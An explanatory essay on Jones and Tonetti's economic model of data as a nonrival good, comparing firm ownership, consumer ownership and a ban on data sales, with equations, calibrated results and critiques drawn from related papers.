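# Christopher Tonetti on who should own data: consumers, firms and data-sharing policy

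## Why the ownership of data is an economic question

Christopher Tonetti, an economist at Stanford, argues that consumers should own the data that companies collect about them, partly for the sake of privacy. He also argues that society gains when data is shared, because many firms can use the same data at once, but a company that owns data often has good reason not to share it. A consumer who owned the data could sell it to every firm that wanted it. Tonetti developed this argument with a Stanford colleague, Charles I. Jones, using a mathematical model of an economy in which firms use data.

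Tonetti and Jones both study economic growth. Tonetti, according to his Stanford GSB profile, works on household finance and on how technologies and ideas spread between firms. Jones is known for research on why incomes rise over the long run. They took their central concept from Paul Romer, who showed in 1990 that economies can keep growing because any number of people can use the same idea.

Jones and Tonetti's *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* took about two years to reach print. In an abstract for a 2018 meeting of the Society for Economic Dynamics, they were already asking who should own data (Jones and Tonetti, 2018). A working paper was public by September 2018, when Stanford's business school ran an article about it, *How Much Is Your Private Data Worth*. The October 2018 draft contains all the core equations. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) released a fuller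 version with a simpler model added at the front (Jones and Tonetti, 2019), and the *American Economic Review* published the final article in September 2020 (Jones and Tonetti, 2020).

### Nonrival goods, ideas and data

A good is nonrival if any number of people or firms can use it at once without using it up. Most goods are rival. Nobody else can eat the rice you eat, and an accountant who spends an hour on one client's books cannot spend that hour on another's.

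Jones and Tonetti illustrate the consequences for data with software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. Engineers train the software on images of possible cancers, labelled with pathology reports and patient outcomes. In one scenario, each hospital owns its images and trains software only on patients from its own network. In another, competing developers can each train on the images of every patient in the United States, or in the whole world. The software is better in the second scenario, so doctors everywhere treat patients better, and every hospital still has its own images. Yet a single hospital may have too little incentive to sell its images widely, because it fears helping a competitor or faces legal obstacles.

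In a 2019 conference talk, the Atlanta Fed's *Research Session 2*, Tonetti contrasted MRI machines with MRI scans. Every doctor could have every scan, but they can't all have the use of every hospital's machine, because a machine scanning one doctor's patient can't be used for another's at the same time.

The same talk covers why nonrival goods are so valuable. A carmaker that doubles its factories, workers and machines should make twice as many cars without having to invent the car again. If its designs also improve, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, which Romer found in ideas and Jones and Tonetti find in data.

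The Center for Growth and Opportunity's commentary *Is data nonrivalrous* objects that the paper's conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The objection has some merit, because a hospital that sells its images still has them all but is no longer the only hospital that does, and that exclusivity may be worth a good deal. Jones and Tonetti use "nonrival" in the technological sense, to describe what can be done with a file. Their model includes the commercial loss separately, as a higher chance that a competitor replaces the seller, and much of their argument depends on how they treat that loss.

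Data also differs from ideas, though both are nonrival and can be represented as strings of ones and zeros. In the paper's terms, an idea is a set of instructions for making something, while data is the remaining kind of information, which still helps in production. With a self-driving car, the sensor readings and the recorded actions of expert drivers are data, and the driving program that engineers produce from them is an idea. The distinction is sometimes unclear. In their 2018 draft, Jones and Tonetti mention DNA, which is a set of instructions that medical researchers also use as data.

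The distinction between data and ideas matters because data is easier to keep from other people, even though a file can be sent in a moment and an idea can take years to teach. A company can encrypt its data and monitor who opens it, but engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs. Everyone in the car industry knows about machine learning, yet each firm still collects and guards its own driving data. Ideas tend to spread eventually whatever the law says. The choice of owner matters more for data because the owner may be able to keep it from spreading.

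### How data enters production

The model has N firms, each selling its own variety of a product. Self-driving cars are the running example, with Tesla, Uber and Waymo among the firms. Every unit that a customer consumes creates one unit of data, much as every mile driven leaves a record. A firm that sells Y_i units therefore generates Y_i units of data, where the subscript i marks one particular firm. Its output is

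Y_i = D_i^η L_i

Here L_i is the firm's labour and D_i is the data it uses. The exponent η (eta) is the importance of data, which is the percentage rise in output when data rises by one percent and labour stays the same. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06, so a firm that doubles its data with the same workers produces about 4 percent more. Data can still matter with such a small exponent, because a firm can multiply its data many times over if other firms' data is for sale, whereas it can double its workforce only by hiring.

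The data that the firm uses comes from two places:

D_i = [αx + (1−α)x̃N]Y_i

The first term is the firm's own data, where own use, x, is the share of the data about its customers that the firm uses. The second term is data from other firms, where broad use, x̃ (read "x-tilde"), is the share of the data about a firm's customers that is sold to other firms. The weight α sets how much a firm's own data counts relative to other firms' data. It is one half in the baseline and has little effect on the results.

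The number of firms, N, appears in the second term only because data is nonrival. All firms in the model are alike, so each generates Y_i units of data, of which a share x̃ is sold. A data intermediary, a business that buys and resells data, combines this data into one bundle of size x̃NY_i, and every firm can use the entire bundle. If data were rival, like steel, the N firms would have to divide the bundle, and each would get only x̃Y_i. If nobody sells data, x̃ is zero, so the second term is zero and each firm learns only from its own customers, however many other firms there are.

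Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Take 100 firms that use all their own data, with α at one half. If no data changes hands, each firm works with half a unit of usable data for every unit it sells. If each firm's data is half for sale, the figure is 25.5 units, or 51 times as much. There is also some feedback, because higher output means more customers' data, which raises output again. Putting the second equation into the first accounts for this:

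Y_i = ([αx + (1−α)x̃N]^η L_i)^(1/(1−η))

With η at 0.06, the firms that trade data produce about 29 percent more with the same labour. If the number of equal-sized firms then doubles to 200, each firm's productivity rises by a further 4 or 5 percent. Without data sales, the doubling does not raise a firm's productivity.

All this assumes that data from any other firm is equally useful to a given firm. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the model therefore fits a single industry, such as radiology or self-driving cars, better than a whole economy. Some evidence they cite does not fit this assumption easily. Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improve as weeks of data on that product accumulate, but that forecasts for a category of products improve little as the number of products in it grows. Adding weeks is like adding more of a firm's own data,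 while adding products is closer to what x̃N stands for, although the products all belonged to one company.

### What sharing costs, and how much of it is best

Against these gains the model sets a loss of privacy. In the simplified form that Jones and Tonetti, in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, use in their online appendix, a person's wellbeing at any moment is

log c − (κ/2)(x²/N) − (κ̃/2)x̃²

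where c is consumption, and κ and κ̃ (kappa and kappa-tilde) measure how much people dislike the use of their data by the firm they bought from and by all the other firms. The cost of own use is divided by N because it involves one firm where broad use involves N of them. The squares make each further disclosure hurt more than the one before: sharing half of everything costs a quarter as much as sharing all of it. Jones and Tonetti set κ̃ at 0.20, which means that having all of one's data go to all firms is as bad as losing about 10 percent of one's consumption. They meant this to be high. They cite a survey in which most of the MIT students asked were willing to hand over three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza.

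The other consequence of sharing falls on the firm's owners. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm's chance of losing its business to a newcomer rises with the amount of its data that others hold:

δ = (δ0/2)x̃²

Economists call such replacement creative destruction. Here δ (delta) is the yearly rate at which it happens, and δ0, set at 0.4, determines how much that rate rises as a firm sells more of its data. A firm that sells all its data faces a rate of 20 percent and can expect to last five years. One that sells half faces 5 percent and can expect to last twenty. The formula linking data sales to replacement is an assumption, and Jones and Tonetti say that it works "somewhat mechanically" because they do not model how a competitor uses the data to take over the market.

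How much data should firms share, then? Jones and Tonetti answer by imagining a social planner who decides for everyone and cares only about consumers' welfare, privacy included. When there are many firms, the planner can ignore each firm's own data, which is tiny beside the bundle. (In the baseline the planner's economy has about 100,000 firms.) Broad use then affects the logarithm of consumption only through the term [η/(1−η)] log x̃, and the planner chooses x̃ to make this as large as possible:

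[η/(1−η)] log x̃ − (κ̃/2)x̃²

Sharing slightly more data adds output at the rate [η/(1−η)]/x̃, which shrinks as x̃ grows. It adds privacy costs at the rate κ̃x̃, which grows. The planner stops where the two are equal, and solving for x̃ gives

x̃ = [η/((1−η)κ̃)]^½

With η at 0.06 and κ̃ at 0.20, the fraction inside the brackets is 0.32. Its square root is 0.56, so the planner shares 56 percent of the data.

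The 56 percent figure depends on the values chosen for η and κ̃, so it is not a measurement. Halving η to 0.03 lowers the planner's share to 39 percent, and doubling it to 0.12 raises the share to 83 percent. If people care nearly five times as much about privacy (κ̃ = 0.99), the share falls to 25 percent. The March 2020 slides for *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti 2020) list the same η and κ̃ as the 56 percent case but give the planner's share as 66 percent, which is what the formula yields for an η of 0.08.

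The value of η is partly a guess. In the model, η determines how much of GDP goes to pay for data, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that the true share is no more than 5 percent, which implies a value close to 0.06. They also looked at image-recognition software, where errors kept falling steadily as researchers went from 10 million training images to 300 million. This supports the shape of their production function, but they could not calculate η from it because nobody knows how much a lower error rate adds to productivity. Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp expect the gains from data to run out, because they treat data as a means of reducing forecast errors, and forecasts can improve only up to a point. Jones and Tonetti suspect that broad use of data would still raise output substantially in that case, but they do not prove it.

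The planner's formula contains no δ0, so it gives no weight to one firm replacing another, which may be an owner's main concern. In *Consumers should own their data*, a column for general readers, Jones and Tonetti explain that when a firm exits, the knowledge of how to make its product survives and a new firm carries on making it. The old shareholders lose their profits and someone else gains them. The planner sees this as only a change of ownership, and so shares data that a firm's owners would rather keep. That is a generous assumption, since the model leaves out job losses and interruptions to service while the new owner takes over.

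Ownership of data would not matter if people could bargain freely. Ronald Coase famously argued that whoever starts out with a right will sell it to whoever values it most, provided that bargaining is easy and contracts can be enforced. A carmaker could pay its customers to sell their data to nobody else, and the outcome would be the same as if the carmaker had owned the data from the start. Jones and Tonetti rule out such deals by assuming that consumers cannot commit to selling to only one firm, either because the law forbids exclusive contracts or because nobody could trust the promise. Without this assumption, their model would give no reason to prefer one owner to another.

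### What the model leaves out

In the model, firms use data to make better products and never use it against their customers. In reality, a seller may learn from purchase records that someone pays little attention to prices and charge that person more, and an insurer may learn of an illness and refuse cover. Jones and Tonetti leave both out on purpose and say that their paper is not a complete account of the pros and cons of sharing data. In the Atlanta Fed talk, Tonetti raised both as possible reasons people want privacy. Even if κ̃ already includes them as part of a general dislike of being known about, it spreads a modest loss evenly over everybody, whereas a refusal of insurance is a large loss to a few people.

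The model has a single representative consumer, so everyone has the same tastes and the same feelings about privacy. Someone with a stigmatised disease and someone with nothing to hide get the same κ̃, and the planner's 56 percent applies to both. Consumers also cannot reward a firm that treats their data well by buying more from it. Jones and Tonetti ruled this out to simplify the algebra, but doing so also removed a pressure that might lead firms to respect privacy even when they own the data.

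Data also costs nothing to produce in the model, because every purchase generates it. Tesla gets driving data from its customers in roughly this way. Jones and Tonetti note that Waymo, however, has built artificial towns and driven test cars around them. A firm that has to spend money to collect data will spend less if it expects others to get the results. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, his slides for the Atlanta talk, Tonetti (2019) listed the effect of ownership on the incentive to collect data among the questions still open.

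## Firm ownership and consumer ownership compared

Tesla collects data from its customers' cars and uses it to develop self-driving software. Its competitor Waymo could use the same data, but Tesla has little reason to sell it. Jones and Tonetti use this example to explain data hoarding, in which a firm keeps data to itself because the data gives it an advantage over competitors. If Tesla's customers owned the data, they could sell it to both Tesla and Waymo. Both companies' software would improve, and new companies could enter the market more easily.

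### What firms do with data they own

A firm that owns its customers' data decides how much to use and how much to sell. It uses all of the data (x = 1) because using more raises output and costs the firm nothing. Its customers bear the loss of privacy, and in the model they cannot respond by buying less.

Selling data does have a cost. Each extra unit that Tesla sells brings in revenue, but it also makes a competitor likelier to take over Tesla's business. Tesla sells until the two effects balance. In Jones and Tonetti's online appendix the condition is

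p(1 − 1/ε)Y = δ0x̃V

The left side is the revenue from selling a slightly larger share of the data, where p is the price the data intermediary pays and Y is the amount of data the firm generates. The term in brackets accounts for the price falling a little as the firm sells more, which reduces revenue by only 2 percent when ε (epsilon) is 50. On the right, δ0x̃ is the increase in the yearly rate of replacement, and V is the firm's market value, which its owners lose if a newcomer replaces it.

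The right side grows as the firm sells more. Selling one more percentage point of its data adds about 0.05 points to the yearly rate of replacement for a firm that already sells 13 percent, and 0.2 points for a firm that sells half. The owners also have a lot to lose, because V is about 35 times a year's profit in the baseline, so they stop at 13 percent.

This condition does not include the privacy parameter κ̃, so a firm would sell the same share of its data regardless of how much its customers cared about privacy.

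Firms that won't sell data to each other can still pool it by merging. Two hospitals that merge can train diagnostic software on data from both sets of patients. Jones and Tonetti note that the firms in their model would all like to merge into one, so data hoarding is also a problem for competition policy.

### What consumers do with data they own

Under consumer ownership, a Tesla driver can sell two licences to the same data. One lets Tesla use it, and the other lets an intermediary bundle it for every other firm. The driver compares the income with the loss of privacy and does not consider whether Tesla might go out of business. (Households own the firms' shares in the model, but no household's data noticeably changes any firm's chances.) The share that consumers sell to other firms is

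x̃ = [η/((1−η)κ̃) · (σ−1)/σ]^½

This is the planner's formula with one extra factor, (σ−1)/σ, where σ (sigma) measures how readily customers switch between products. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 4, so the factor is three quarters.

The extra factor comes from the markup on goods. Each firm is the only seller of its variety and charges a third more than the product costs to make. To sell more, it must lower its price, so additional output is worth less to the firm than to its customers. The firm values data because it raises output, so it will pay only three quarters of what the data is worth to society. At this lower price, consumers sell 49 percent of their data, while the planner would share 56 percent.

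When consumers own their data, firms know that each purchase gives the customer data to sell, so they charge about 5 percent more for their products in the baseline. Consumers therefore do not simply keep the income from selling data. The price minus that income follows the same formula as under firm ownership. Since consumer ownership is not mainly a transfer of money from firms to their customers, any large gain has to come from better use of the data.

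A little evidence from outside the model suggests that control makes people more willing to share. Jones and Tonetti cite Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that genetic testing spread more where privacy rules let patients control whether others could pass on their results. But this finding is about taking a test, not selling the results to many buyers.

### The baseline results

The 2019 working paper by Jones and Tonetti gives these results for the baseline:

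| | Social planner | Consumer ownership | Firm ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own use (x) | 56% | 49% | 100% |
| Broad use (x̃) | 56% | 49% | 13% |
| Consumption per person (model units) | 45.3 | 44.7 | 40.7 |
| Yearly rate of replacement | 6.4% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Consumption-equivalent welfare | 1 | 0.995 | 0.925 |

The last row means that people under firm ownership are as well off as they would be in the planner's outcome with 7.5 percent less to consume. Under consumer ownership the loss is half a percent.

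People consume about 10 percent less under firm ownership than under the planner. Nearly nine tenths of that gap comes from less data being used, and the rest comes from the economy having fewer and larger firms. But people also gain privacy worth about 3 percent of consumption, because firms share so little data.

In the baseline, consumer ownership does better than firm ownership because data circulates more widely. The amount in circulation nearly quadruples, which is awkward for anyone who favours consumer ownership for the sake of privacy. Under firm ownership, firms overuse their own data, but the model has so many firms that the overuse adds practically nothing to the welfare loss. People also have more privacy from all the other firms than they would choose.

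A government could close the remaining half a percent with two subsidies, according to the published appendix by Jones and Tonetti. One is a subsidy on firms' revenue, at a rate s given by

1 + s = 1/[η + (1−η)(σ−1)/σ]

This makes additional output more valuable to firms, so they pay more for data and consumers sell 56 percent of theirs, the share the planner would choose. The other subsidy goes to people who start firms, because too few do when the inventor of a new product captures only part of its value to society. With the baseline values, the formulas give subsidies of about 31 percent of revenue and 7 percent of the cost of entry. It would be more sensible to leave the gap alone, because these subsidies are very large for a gain of half a percent and the household budget in the appendix contains no tax to pay for them.

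### When firm ownership does better

Jones and Tonetti were least sure about the parameters for privacy and replacement, so they tried values from 0.02 to 0.99 for each, at three values of η. For every combination they divided welfare under consumer ownership by welfare under firm ownership, so a ratio above one means consumer ownership is better.

| Importance of data (η) | Lowest ratio | Mean ratio |
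|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.999 | 1.029 |
| 0.06 | 0.998 | 1.055 |
| 0.12 | 0.993 | 1.082 |

Firm ownership sometimes does better than consumer ownership, but never by more than 0.7 percent. This happens when selling data poses little risk to firms and people care a lot about privacy. With the other parameters at their baseline values, the formulas imply that firms sell the same share of data as the planner when δ0 is about a tenth of κ̃, compared with twice κ̃ in the baseline. For example, if κ̃ is 0.99 and δ0 is 0.10, the planner shares 25 percent of the data, firms sell 26 percent and consumers sell 22 percent.

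The firms in this example hold data back to protect themselves from competitors, and the amount they sell happens to be close to the right one for customers who want privacy. If δ0 falls to 0.02, the same firms sell 57 percent of their data, which is far too much. Jones and Tonetti therefore attribute the cases where firm ownership does better to chance, which seems fair.

The means are less informative than the minimums because they depend on the range of values that Jones and Tonetti chose to try, so a mean of 1.055 is not a forecast that consumer ownership would make people 5.5 percent better off. The test also varies only the numbers in the model and keeps the assumptions that consumers cannot sell their data exclusively, that one person's data reveals nothing about anyone else, and that firms use data only to improve production.

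### Exclusive contracts

All these results depend on ruling out the free bargaining that Coase had in mind. If Tesla could offer customers a discount for promising to sell their data to nobody else, a large enough discount would persuade them. Jones and Tonetti agree that this would bring back the limited data sharing seen under firm ownership.

Both sides would be content with this deal, but it would still be inefficient. It would protect Tesla's owners from a loss that would have been a newcomer's gain, and the newcomer is not a party to the deal.

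Jones and Tonetti suggest that a legal ban or a lack of trust could stand in the way of such deals. Trust matters because data, unlike an apple that has been eaten, can be sold again, and the buyer cannot be sure that the seller won't do so. The legal ban is the more convincing obstacle, because a carmaker whose own equipment records the data could probably do a lot to stop customers from selling it elsewhere.

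Jones and Tonetti also point to news stories about firms that sold or used data after publicly saying they would not. But they need to assume that consumers cannot keep such promises, and these stories are about firms. The stories also fit rather badly with the claim that firms sell too little data. In practice, consumer ownership would probably need an accompanying law against exclusive contracts.

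Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had suggested that access to data may be more important than ownership. Jones and Tonetti respond that ownership is likely to influence access. In their own model, however, ownership influences access only if the owners cannot sign access away.

Dosis and Sand-Zantman (2023), in *The Ownership of Data*, give a different account of why ownership matters. They model a single firm whose service generates valuable data, and whose users lose privacy when someone makes money from that data. The trade-off is between the firm exploiting the data too much and processing it too little. Both the firm and its users prefer user ownership when the data is worth little, and firm ownership when it is worth a lot. The trade-off remains when the owner has a wider choice of contracts.

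The two models disagree most about valuable data. Jones and Tonetti find that the average advantage of consumer ownership grows with the importance of data, while Dosis and Sand-Zantman favour firm ownership when data is valuable. Each model omits the effect behind the other's result. Jones and Tonetti treat data as useful without any processing, so in their model taking ownership away from firms cannot discourage them from working on it. Dosis and Sand-Zantman do not consider nonrivalry, as Jones and Tonetti point out, so they miss the benefit of selling the same data to many firms. The better owner for a given kind of data may depend on whether it needs a lot of costly work by one firm or is useful to many firms with little or no processing.

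### When one person's data reveals another's

Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar raise a more serious problem for consumer ownership in *Too Much Data*, which is that one person's data often reveals something about other people. Economists call this an externality, an effect on someone who has no say in the transaction.

If two sisters own their genetic data and one sells hers, the buyer can infer a good deal about the other. The second sister's data is then worth less to the buyer, and she has less privacy left to protect. She may therefore sell at a low price, although she would have preferred that neither of them sold. When many people are in this position, the price of data falls and people sell too much. Giving each person ownership doesn't help, because each owner still ignores what the sale reveals about others.

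This cannot happen in Jones and Tonetti's model, because a household's loss of privacy depends only on the share of its own data that firms use, and a single representative household decides for everybody. The household that sells the data therefore bears the entire loss.

The formulas give a rough estimate of this effect. If consumers took account of only three quarters of the privacy loss caused by their sales, they would sell 56 percent of their data, exactly the planner's share, because the externality would cancel the effect of the low price. If they took account of only a quarter, they would sell 98 percent. In the baseline, even if consumers sold all their data, welfare would be about 3 percent below the planner's outcome, compared with 7.5 percent below under firm ownership.

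The result is very different if people care a lot about privacy. With κ̃ at 0.99, selling everything would leave them about 31 percent worse off than under the planner, compared with about 3 percent under firm ownership. So the objection is strongest for data that is both sensitive and revealing about other people. Genetic data fits that description, and medical data, which Jones and Tonetti often use as an example, may too.

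### Data as an input to research

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms use data to produce more of what they already sell. Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, assume instead that firms use data to invent new products, so the knowledge remains after the data goes out of date. In their main model too, consumers own the data, and they consider their own loss of privacy. Yet the economy uses four or five times as much data as the planner would choose.

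The cause is again a markup, but it now has the opposite effect. Firms that hold patents charge high prices for the inputs they sell, so manufacturers buy fewer of them and hire more workers instead. This leaves fewer workers for research, and inventors compensate by using more data. Cong and colleagues find that subsidising researchers' wages would fix this, but a tax on data would not, because it would not bring any workers back into research.

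When Cong and colleagues compare the two kinds of ownership, they add a cost of processing data, because firms that owned data and could process it for free would use all of it. In the long run, data use per person can keep growing under firm ownership but shrinks under consumer ownership, by about 3 percent a year with their parameter values. It shrinks because extra income matters less to people as they become richer, while the loss of privacy matters just as much. They do not say which regime leaves people better off.

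They also test hoarding directly, by letting established firms resell old data to newcomers who might replace them. At the replacement risk Jones and Tonetti use, established firms want to sell all their data, while the planner would have them sell 53 percent. These firms sell too little only once the risk is about 70 times as high. This casts some doubt on how general hoarding is. It may be a problem mainly for firms like Tesla, which need data continually to improve a product, and less of one for firms that use data once to invent something and then rely on a patent.

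*Endogenous Growth Under Multiple Uses of Data*, by Cong, Wei and colleagues (2021), models an economy in which firms use the same data for both production and research. Consumers in this model sell too little data because the markup lowers its price, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and because they receive nothing for the benefit that today's discoveries bring to future inventors. Economic growth is permanently slower as a result, so the loss could eventually become much larger than the half a percent in Jones and Tonetti's baseline.

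## What a ban on data sales would cost

A government worried about privacy might forbid firms to sell data, a regime Jones and Tonetti call "Outlaw Sales". Firms still own the data about their customers and use all of it (x = 1), but sell none (x̃ = 0). The law could also limit firms' use of their own data, though the model's formulas suggest that this matters much less than banning sales, since halving that use lowers output by only about 4 percent.

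In the baseline, consumption-equivalent welfare is 0.396 under the ban, a loss equivalent to 60 percent of consumption. It is 0.925 when firms own the data, so the ban does far more harm than data hoarding by firms.

Jones and Tonetti divide the loss into three parts. They measure each part in log points (differences between natural logarithms) because log points, unlike percentages, add up to the total.

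| Part of the loss | Log points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Level of consumption | −0.704 | People consume about half as much |
| Growth | −0.255 | Consumption grows by 0.67 percent a year instead of 0.79 |
| Privacy | +0.032 | A gain worth about 3 percent of consumption |
| Total | −0.927 | Welfare is 0.396 of the planner's |

Compared with firm ownership, the ban adds almost no privacy, because firms that own data already keep most of it to themselves. The privacy gained by stopping the remaining sales is worth less than 0.2 percent of consumption, while consumption falls by 45 percent.

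The ban would do little better if people cared much more about privacy. With κ̃ at 0.99, the planner shares so little data that people already have most of the privacy they want. Under the formulas, the ban's privacy gain over the planner's outcome is still worth 3 percent of consumption, and consumption still falls by nearly half.

In the model, a ban on data sales slows growth. The number of firms rises with population, so when firms trade data, each has more data to learn from every year. Under the ban, a firm learns only from its own customers, and the average firm does not get bigger. After a century, the slower growth alone would leave consumption about 12 percent lower.

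This effect is modest, but it adds a lot to the total loss because the model gives great weight to the distant future. People discount the future by 2.5 percent a year, but the population grows by 2 percent a year, so the net discount rate is only 0.5 percent. Jones and Tonetti chose 2 percent as a compromise between population growth in rich countries, about 1 percent, and growth in the number of research workers, about 4 percent. With 1 percent population growth, the growth part of the loss would shrink from 0.255 to about 0.04. Leaving out the growth part altogether would raise welfare under the ban from 0.396 to 0.51, which is still very low.

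### Where the loss comes from

Jones and Tonetti attribute most of the loss to firms no longer learning from one another. They do not calculate this effect separately, but their formulas make it possible. The planner's economy has about 100,000 firms, each sharing 56 percent of its data. For every unit it sells, a firm there has about 56,000 times as much usable data as a firm under the ban. The effect on the logarithm of consumption is

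ln(56,000) × η/(1−η) = 10.9 × 0.064 = 0.70

This is nearly the whole of the 0.704 in the table. The remainder comes from the ban economy having fewer and larger firms.

The same arithmetic explains why the ban is much worse than firm ownership, even though firms that own data sell only 13 percent of it. Raising sales from zero to 13 percent multiplies a firm's usable data by about 11,000, while raising them from there to the planner's 56 percent multiplies it by only five. A complete ban prevents even the first sales, which bring most of the benefit.

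The result therefore depends on 100,000 firms all being able to learn from each other. This is hard to reconcile with Jones and Tonetti's statement that the model best suits a single industry, since far fewer than 100,000 firms are developing self-driving cars, for example. They also warn that their numbers are an illustration, not a formal calibration to the American economy. Their March 2020 slides give an even lower figure for welfare under the ban, 0.343, with growth of 0.50 percent a year compared with the planner's 0.67 percent, but these results do not match the parameter values listed.

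### Data that is useful only to its collector

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's commentary argues that data is often what economists call a specific asset, with little value outside the firm that collected it. Gabriel Nicholas and Michael Weinberg of the NYU School of Law asked people ranging from junior engineers to senior executives how they would use data exported from Facebook to build a competing product. They concluded that the data was not enough to recreate Facebook and was too closely tailored to it to be much use for anything else.

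The commentary's other main example is the bankruptcy of Caesars Entertainment, a subsidiary of a casino company. Assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, more than any of its other assets. But the ombudsman expected the programme to be hard to sell, because buyers would struggle to combine it with their own.

The commentary goes too far when it says that the model breaks down if other firms' data is useless. Each firm would still have its own data, as it does under the ban, and would go on producing. (The objection does apply to a variant in Jones and Tonetti's online appendix, which multiplies the two kinds of data together instead of adding them. A complete ban would then stop production entirely.)

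However, the objection has a large effect on the size of the loss. Suppose that a firm can learn from only 100 other firms, or only 10, and that nothing else changes, including the share of data that firms sell. The formulas then give these losses of consumption from a ban:

| Other firms with useful data | Loss compared with the planner | Loss compared with firm ownership |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50% | 45% |
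| 100 | 23% | 15% |
| 10 | 11% | 5% |

A ban on data sales does not slow growth if the number of firms that can use each firm's data stays fixed as the economy grows. Jones and Tonetti point out that an economy in which every firm sells data to ten others grows no faster than one in which no firm sells data.

So the objection removes more than half of the baseline loss, but the ban would still do harm. Compared with the planner's outcome, the gain in privacy would outweigh the lost output only if a firm could learn from at most one other firm. That may be roughly true of loyalty programmes and social media profiles, which record people's dealings with one company. It is much less plausible for medical scans, which any developer of diagnostic software could use.

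According to the commentary, many companies also cannot make good use even of their own data. In an IBM review cited there, a quarter of technology projects failed outright and about as many showed no return. A ban would cost such companies little directly, but their customers might still lose out if better-run firms could no longer buy the data.

### How much does more data help?

The loss also depends heavily on η, which measures the importance of data. The formulas imply that a ban lowers consumption relative to the planner's outcome by about 28 percent when η is 0.03 and about 79 percent when η is 0.12.

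Jones and Tonetti chose their value by asking what share of GDP goes to pay for data. Under consumer ownership, the model gives this share as

[η/(1−η)] × (σ−1)/σ

The baseline uses a figure of 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti call a "casual guess" at the most that data could account for. They treat 10 percent, which implies an η of about 0.12, as a firm upper limit.

The image-recognition studies that support the form of Jones and Tonetti's production function cover a much smaller range of data sizes than the ban calculation does. Jones and Tonetti averaged five estimates based on Google's and Facebook's results and found that doubling the number of images reduced errors by about 6 percent. But the largest sample in Google's 2017 study was 30 times the smallest, whereas the planner would give firms 56,000 times as much data as they have under the ban. If the gains stopped once a firm had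 30 times its own data, the ban would lower consumption by about 20 percent instead of 50.

Farboodi and Veldkamp (2024), in *A Model of the Data Economy*, expect the gains from more data to level off eventually, because forecasts can improve only so far. But a firm with little data may see increasing returns at first, as better predictions bring more customers, who generate more data. They criticise models that put data directly into productivity, including Jones and Tonetti's, for missing this tension. They make an exception for data used in research, which can sustain growth in their model too.

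Newer estimates of what data is worth mostly suggest a smaller η than 0.06:

- *Valuing the U.S. Data Economy* adds up what American businesses spend on producing their own data. *Valuing the U.S. Data Economy* puts this investment at $186 billion in 2021, which was less than 1 percent of GDP.
- Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, treat data as an asset and infer how much of it firms have from the quality of their revenue forecasts. Their estimate, which The Living Library quotes, is that data is worth about 1.5 percent of GDP.
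- *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* estimates that the extra profits firms earn from data exceed 2 percent of GDP, on top of the investment that GDP already includes.
- Farboodi and Veldkamp calculate that American GDP should have been 3 to 6 percent higher each year from 2003 to 2018, because people pay for many services with their data.

These estimates measure different things, and none is exactly the yearly payment for data that the model requires. They may also be too low, because data that firms hoard earns less than it could. If the share were 1.5 percent, η would be about 0.02 and the ban would lower consumption by about 19 percent, before allowing for data that only some firms can use. The baseline figure of 0.396 looks much too pessimistic, but losing even several percent of consumption would be a large sacrifice for the privacy gained.

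### When a ban is better for some consumers

Jones and Tonetti's model has one representative consumer, so it cannot show whether a ban would help some people and hurt others. Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026), in *Privacy for Sale*, examine this question with a model of a single seller whose customers differ. Each purchase creates a record that the seller may sell to a third party, such as an advertiser. They compare three regimes:

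- Under unrestricted sales, which they call "data anarchy", the seller cannot credibly promise to keep a record private, so it sells every record.
- Under a ban, it sells none.
- Under a data market, the law enforces firms' promises about privacy. The seller can then offer a private version of its product and a cheaper version whose buyers allow it to sell their data.

The effect on consumers depends on what Dworczak and colleagues call the "privacy β", which measures how people's dislike of data use varies with how much they would pay for the product. It is positive if the people who value the product most also lose most when others use their data. Richer people, for example, may be willing to pay more for both the product and privacy. It is negative if the people who value the product least lose most, as when lenders or insurers use data to offer poorer customers worse terms.

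If one customer values a product at $12 and another values it at $20, the seller charges both $12 under a ban on data sales. The first customer finds the product barely worth buying, and the second gains $8.

Suppose the seller starts selling its customers' data, and the first customer values the lost privacy at $1 and the second at $3. The seller has to cut its price to $11 to keep the first customer. This exactly compensates the first customer, but the second saves $1 and loses $3 in privacy, so the second customer's gain from the purchase falls from $8 to $6. If the privacy losses were reversed, the seller would have to cut the price to $9, and the second customer's gain would rise to $10. Selling data can therefore benefit consumers who dislike it, if the price falls far enough.

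In the positive case, a data market can still leave the second customer worse off than a ban would. The seller can charge $11 for the ordinary version and $14 for a private one, because this customer would pay up to $3 more to avoid the loss of privacy. Under the ban, the same product with the same privacy costs $12, which is $2 less, because the seller can't charge for privacy separately.

Dworczak and colleagues find that this pattern holds generally when the privacy β is positive. Customers who value the product above a certain level prefer the ban, and those below it do at least as well under the market. Some of these lower-value customers can buy the product only because revenue from their data makes them profitable to serve. The market is at least as good as the ban for everyone only if the private version costs no more than the product would under the ban. When the privacy β is negative,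 the market is always at least as good for everyone.

This is a better argument for a ban than any in Jones and Tonetti's model, but it applies only to some consumers, and it assumes that firms keep their promises in the alternative regime. If those promises are not enforced, the market reverts to unrestricted data sales. By contrast, Jones and Tonetti's version of consumer ownership requires that consumers be unable to promise their data to a single firm.

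*Privacy for Sale* also leaves out the productivity gains from sharing data, and forgoing those gains accounts for nearly all of the loss in Jones and Tonetti's model. In *Privacy for Sale*, the third party uses a record to target the person it describes, and no firm improves its product by learning from other firms' customers. The customer who saves $2 under the ban could easily lose more if the ban also made medical software less accurate and cars less safe.

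## How the GDPR and other data laws compare with consumer ownership

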